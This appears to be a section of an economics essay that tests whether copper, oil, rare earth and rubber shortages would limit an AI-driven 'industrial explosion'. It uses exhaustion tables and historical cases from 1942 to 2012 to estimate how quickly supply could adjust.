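A tenfold increase in the world economy takes 77 years at 3% growth and four years at Binder's rate of 0.59 a year. A comparison with the past 10,000 years leaves out this difference in speed. New mines, new materials and more efficient machines ended many past shortages, but they took years to develop, and they might arrive too late in an economy that doubles every 14 months.

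### Copper at two growth rates

Companies have 980 million tonnes of copper in reserve and mine 23 million tonnes a year. The table shows the exponential index for these figures and for some larger stocks.

| Copper available | Years at 3% growth | Years at Binder's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Present reserves | 27 | 5.5 |
| 5 times present reserves | 67 | 8.2 |
| 100 times present reserves | 162 | 13 |
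| All the copper in the earth's crust | 483 | 30 |

At 3% growth, a forecaster who underestimates the stock by a factor of five gets the exhaustion date wrong by 39 years. At Binder's rate, the same mistake shifts the date by less than three years. The USGS estimates that the copper left in the ground, discovered or not, is only slightly more than five times present reserves.

The calculation assumes that nobody recycles copper, that nothing replaces it, and that its use grows in step with output. Recycling would make little difference. At 3% growth, products made 20 years ago contain about 55% as much copper as those made this year, so recycling them adds substantially to supply. At Binder's rate, they would contain less than a thousandth of 1% as much. Recycling all the copper in use today would supply the world for only about one more year. Flanagan estimates that even in 2025, recycling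 discarded products yielded only 160,000 tonnes of copper in the United States, about 7% of the country's consumption.

Substitution could do more, but manufacturers would have to keep substituting. Halving the copper in every product would extend the life of present reserves by just over a year, and replacing 90% of it would add almost four years. To keep copper use constant, manufacturers would have to halve the amount per unit of output every 14 months. They have alternatives for many uses, including aluminium for power cables, plastic for water pipes and optical fibre for telephone lines. If they stopped using copper in new products, it would no longer limit growth, but demand for the replacements would rise sharply.

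Assuming that copper use grows in step with output is probably too optimistic. Today's mines add about 3% a year to the roughly 800 million tonnes already in use. If the world's buildings and machines multiplied at Binder's rate and contained as much copper as they do now, adding to them would take about 470 million tonnes a year from the start, or 20 times present mine output. Present reserves would then last 1.4 years, and reserves five times as large would last 3.3 years.

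In practice, the mines would fail to meet demand long before the copper ran out. Even on the more lenient calculation, they would have to produce 26 times as much as they do now by the time present reserves were exhausted, after five and a half years.

### How many doublings fit

An error in the stock that hardly changes the date of exhaustion can still make a large difference to how big the economy gets. If the world has five times as much copper as expected, it can build roughly five times as many machines, even if it does so in less than three extra years. The number of doublings needed to make the economy M times as large is

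n = ln(M)/0.693

If output doubles every year or two, an economy can grow tenfold in about three to seven years, because that takes 3.3 doublings. A resource limit could therefore be only a few years away and still leave room for the economy to grow tenfold first.

The table applies the formula to the limits discussed earlier. The last column uses Binder's lower rate of 0.32, which accounts for people consuming part of the output.

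| Possible limit | Size of economy, compared with today's | Doublings | Years at 0.59 | Years at 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil, with current technology | 2 to 5 times | 1 to 2.3 | 1 to 3 | 2 to 5 |
| Copper, with the same amount per machine | 7 times | 2.8 | 3 | 6 |
| Heat from nuclear or fossil energy | 100 times | 6.6 | 8 | 14 |
| Davidson and Hadshar's limit on energy | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10 to 13 | 12 to 16 | 22 to 29 |

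The copper row assumes that the USGS estimate is right and that companies can extract all the copper it counts. If growth stopped there, the economy would still have grown as much in three years as it would in 65 years at 3%. The first two limits also apply only to today's methods, so much depends on how soon industry could replace those methods. Past shortages give some idea of how long that takes.

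### Oil, 1973 to 1986

Oil prices quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, but world consumption soon recovered and reached about 64 million barrels a day in 1979, when the Iranian revolution set off a second price rise. Consumption then fell to about 58 million in 1983. OPEC tried to keep the price up by producing less, and its output fell from about 31 million barrels a day in 1979 to 16 million in 1985. Saudi Arabia eventually gave up supporting the price and raised production, and oil fell from about $30 a barrel in November 1985 to about $12 the following summer.

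Most of the adjustment relied on technology that already existed. American power companies switched from oil to coal and nuclear power, and oil's share of the country's electricity fell from 17% in 1973 to 4% in 1985. France decided in March 1974 to build a large series of nuclear reactors, and the first began supplying power in 1980. In December 1975 Congress required carmakers to roughly double the fuel economy of new cars by 1985. They did, but drivers kept their old cars for years, so the average fuel consumption of cars on the road fell more slowly.

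New oil also took a long time to reach the market. BP discovered the Forties field in the North Sea in 1970 and produced its first oil there in 1975. Later, with tight oil, about ten years passed between the start of the price rise and the surplus. The 12 years from 1973 to 1986 are an overestimate of how long industry needed, though, because OPEC kept the price high well after demand had begun to fall.

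### Rare earths after 2010

Rare earths are 17 metals used in small amounts in magnets, catalysts and electronics. In 2010 China mined more than 90% of the world's supply. That July it cut its export quota for the second half of the year to 7,976 tonnes, from 28,417 tonnes a year earlier, according to Knowledge at Wharton (2010). Prices rose steeply until mid-2011 but had fallen by more than half by the end of 2012. Conversable Economist's *The Rare Earths Shortage* (2015) calls this another example of market forces at work.

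Buyers adapted before the new mines were ready. Cato Institute's *Global Industry Will Outmaneuver China’s Rare Earth Export Controls* summarises the argument by Tupy, one of the researchers who re-scored Simon's bet, that exporters evaded the quotas, refineries changed their catalysts, and magnet makers used less of the metals or switched to other technology. Production in the United States and Australia then reduced China's share of output to about 70% by 2014. China ended the quotas after the World Trade Organization ruled against them. By then, according to Quartz's *Why China couldn’t corner the market on high-tech metals*, they had done little to control the market.

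The shortage was unusually easy to solve. The half-year quota fell by about 20,000 tonnes, the weight of copper that the world's mines produce in eight hours. Companies also knew where to find more. The Mountain Pass mine in California, which had closed by 2002 after China undercut it, could reopen. In Western Australia, the company Lynas had mined its first ore in 2008.

The new supply did not end the dependence on China either. In April 2025 China suspended exports of some rare earths and magnets in response to American tariffs. Human Progress cites the events of 2010 as evidence that markets would weaken China's hold again. But China could still threaten manufacturers 15 years later, because they had adapted to the earlier cuts without ending their dependence on it.

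### Synthetic rubber, 1942 to 1945

The American rubber shortage was much more severe. Japan's conquest of Southeast Asia in early 1942 cut off 97% of the US supply of natural rubber (Field 2026, *The World War II US Rubber Famine*). The government responded by building 51 plants to make synthetic rubber. ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) describes companies, universities and the government sharing patents, which rival firms would normally have guarded.

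The production figures in the table, from the Polymer Science Learning Center, are for GR-S, the main synthetic rubber. The consumption figures are Field's and include natural rubber. Both are in long tons, which are slightly heavier than tonnes.

| Year | GR-S produced | All rubber consumed |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | not given | 781,000 |
| 1942 | 3,721 | 394,000 |
| 1943 | 182,259 | 489,000 |
| 1944 | 670,268 | 711,000 |
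| 1945 | 756,042 | not given |

Production of the synthetic rubber GR-S grew 180-fold in two years, far faster than the economy in Binder's model. Even so, Americans used half as much rubber in 1942 as in 1941, and still 9% less in 1944. The government imposed a speed limit of 35 miles per hour and rationed petrol, mainly to save tyres. Field thinks the shortage probably made the Allies' original plan to invade France in 1943 impossible.

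Synthetic rubber was also an imperfect substitute. Manufacturers had to blend it with natural rubber for almost every product, and some products, such as aircraft tyres, needed natural rubber alone. The national stock of natural rubber shrank from 634,000 long tons in April 1942 to 94,000 at the end of 1944. Synthetic rubber piled up unused because there was too little natural rubber to mix with it. Officials expected the natural rubber to run out in 1946 if the war continued.

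### Research, permits and construction

The next table shows the stages of two of these projects, the rubber plant at Institute, West Virginia, and the pipeline that brought Alaskan oil to market. The dates for the plant come from the West Virginia Encyclopedia.

| Stage | Rubber plant | Alaskan pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Research or exploration | August 1940 to August 1941 | Oil discovered in 1968 |
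| Approval and preparation | August 1941 to April 1942 | 1969 to November 1973 |
| Construction to first output | April 1942 to January 1943 | November 1973 to June 1977 |

Construction of the rubber plant took less than ten months out of a total of almost two and a half years. The January date is for the first of four units making butadiene, the main ingredient of GR-S. The pipeline took three and a half years to build, after nearly five years of disputes over land claims and environmental damage.

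AI might help most with research, but much of the difficulty lies in making a laboratory process work in a factory. *Synthetic Rubber* (1958), a U.S. Senate study by the economist Robert Solo, quotes testimony from August 1942 by the chemist Chaim Weizmann. He complained that oil companies had planned to make butadiene from butane and then switched to butylene six months later than they should have. A better simulation might have shown them the problem sooner. In *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee* (1942), Conant, Compton and Baruch told the government to stop changing its plans.

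AI could write the environmental assessment for a permit in minutes, but residents and courts might still want months to consider it. Lynas waited until September 2012 for a licence to operate its refinery in Malaysia, while residents protested about radioactive waste. Governments can act quickly in an emergency. Congress approved the Alaskan pipeline within weeks of the 1973 oil embargo, after years of delay. A government that badly wanted an industrial explosion might approve mines as quickly, though it would override some valid objections.

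Construction would speed up if robots worked day and night. Human workers built Tesla's Shanghai factory in 168 days in 2019. But builders also need equipment from other factories. The wartime rubber plants competed with aircraft fuel refineries for boilers, pumps and valves, and the three largest plants making butadiene from petroleum did not start until 1944. The plants that made it from alcohol were simpler, needed less equipment, and supplied three quarters of the butadiene produced by June 1944.

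Adding workers does not shorten every delay. In March 1942 Congress paid for plantations of guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber, but the plants take four years to mature. Farmers ploughed most of them under before they yielded much. Better breeding might make the plants mature sooner.

### Can the record be extrapolated?

Optimists infer that because prices and invention have so far averted every global exhaustion that was forecast, they will probably avert the next one. The evidence covers coal, oil, phosphorus and many metals over 160 years, and the forecasters included capable geologists with good data. Conventional crude output is a partial exception because it did level off.

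A more serious weakness is that some of these forecasts failed because demand slowed, not because invention increased supply. Slower growth in demand did more than new supply to prevent a copper shortage after 1970, and people stopped wanting British coal long before it ran out. In an industrial explosion, by definition, demand for materials as a whole doesn't slow down, so past slowdowns are poor evidence that such an economy would have enough materials.

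The record comes from economies growing by a few percent a year, so a sceptic would infer that it can't show what would happen at much higher rates. The arithmetic supports this, since Binder's rate is about 20 times a 3% growth rate. If discovery, research, permits and construction all became 20 times faster as well, shortages would unfold as before, but in less time. The table shows how fast that would be.

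| Past adjustment | Time taken | Growth in that time at Binder's rate | Time taken if 20 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average new mine | 17 years | 23,000-fold | 10 months |
| Oil, 1973 to the 1986 price fall | 12 years | 1,200-fold | 7 months |
| Rare earths, to the end of 2012 | 2.5 years | 4-fold | 7 weeks |
| Synthetic rubber, 1942 to 1944 | 2 years | 3-fold | 5 weeks |

Speeding everything up by a factor of 20 would mean opening a mine in ten months, which is conceivable if geologists have already found the ore and the government waives most of the rules. It would also have meant building the first rubber unit at Institute in two weeks, which is hard to believe even with robots. Some steps would probably speed up by less, so shortages would last longer relative to the pace of growth than they have in the past.

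Fast growth can also make adjustment easier, so sceptics could be too pessimistic. After 1973, much of the delay in adjusting came from people's reluctance to scrap old cars and power stations. If 7% of machines wear out each year, then at 3% growth only about 18% of machines are less than two years old. At Binder's rate, the share is 73%. At that rate, a manufacturer that replaced copper with aluminium in its new motors would change most of the motors in use within two years, without scrapping any early.

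The rubber programme shows that production of one material can grow far faster than Binder's rate. But it cost about $700 million to build, well under 1% of a year's national income, and it could take steel and machinery from the rest of the economy. When every industry doubles at once, none can expand by taking inputs from the others, which is a good reason to doubt that the programme could be repeated for dozens of materials simultaneously. This objection applies less to the early years, when an automated economy would still be small and could buy what it needed from the existing one.

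A shortage would also slow the growth that caused it. If copper supply could double only every four years, industries that could not do without copper would grow at that rate, and engineers would have more time to find a substitute. Output would fall only if supplies shrank, as rubber supplies did in 1942. War and export restrictions caused the sudden losses in the examples here, and depletion would normally reduce supplies more slowly.

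Companies could shorten the delay by preparing, but they might not. Dwight Eisenhower, then an army major, warned in 1930 that a war would cut off America's rubber and proposed planting 400,000 acres of guayule, but nothing came of it. In February 1941 Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's lending, cancelled a plan for synthetic rubber plants because he did not want to waste public money. Field calculates that stockpiling natural rubber before the war would have cost about $780 million, compared with more than $2 billion to build and run the synthetic plants. Mining companies would face a similar decision before an industrial explosion, since they would have to pay for many times their present capacity without knowing whether anyone would need it.
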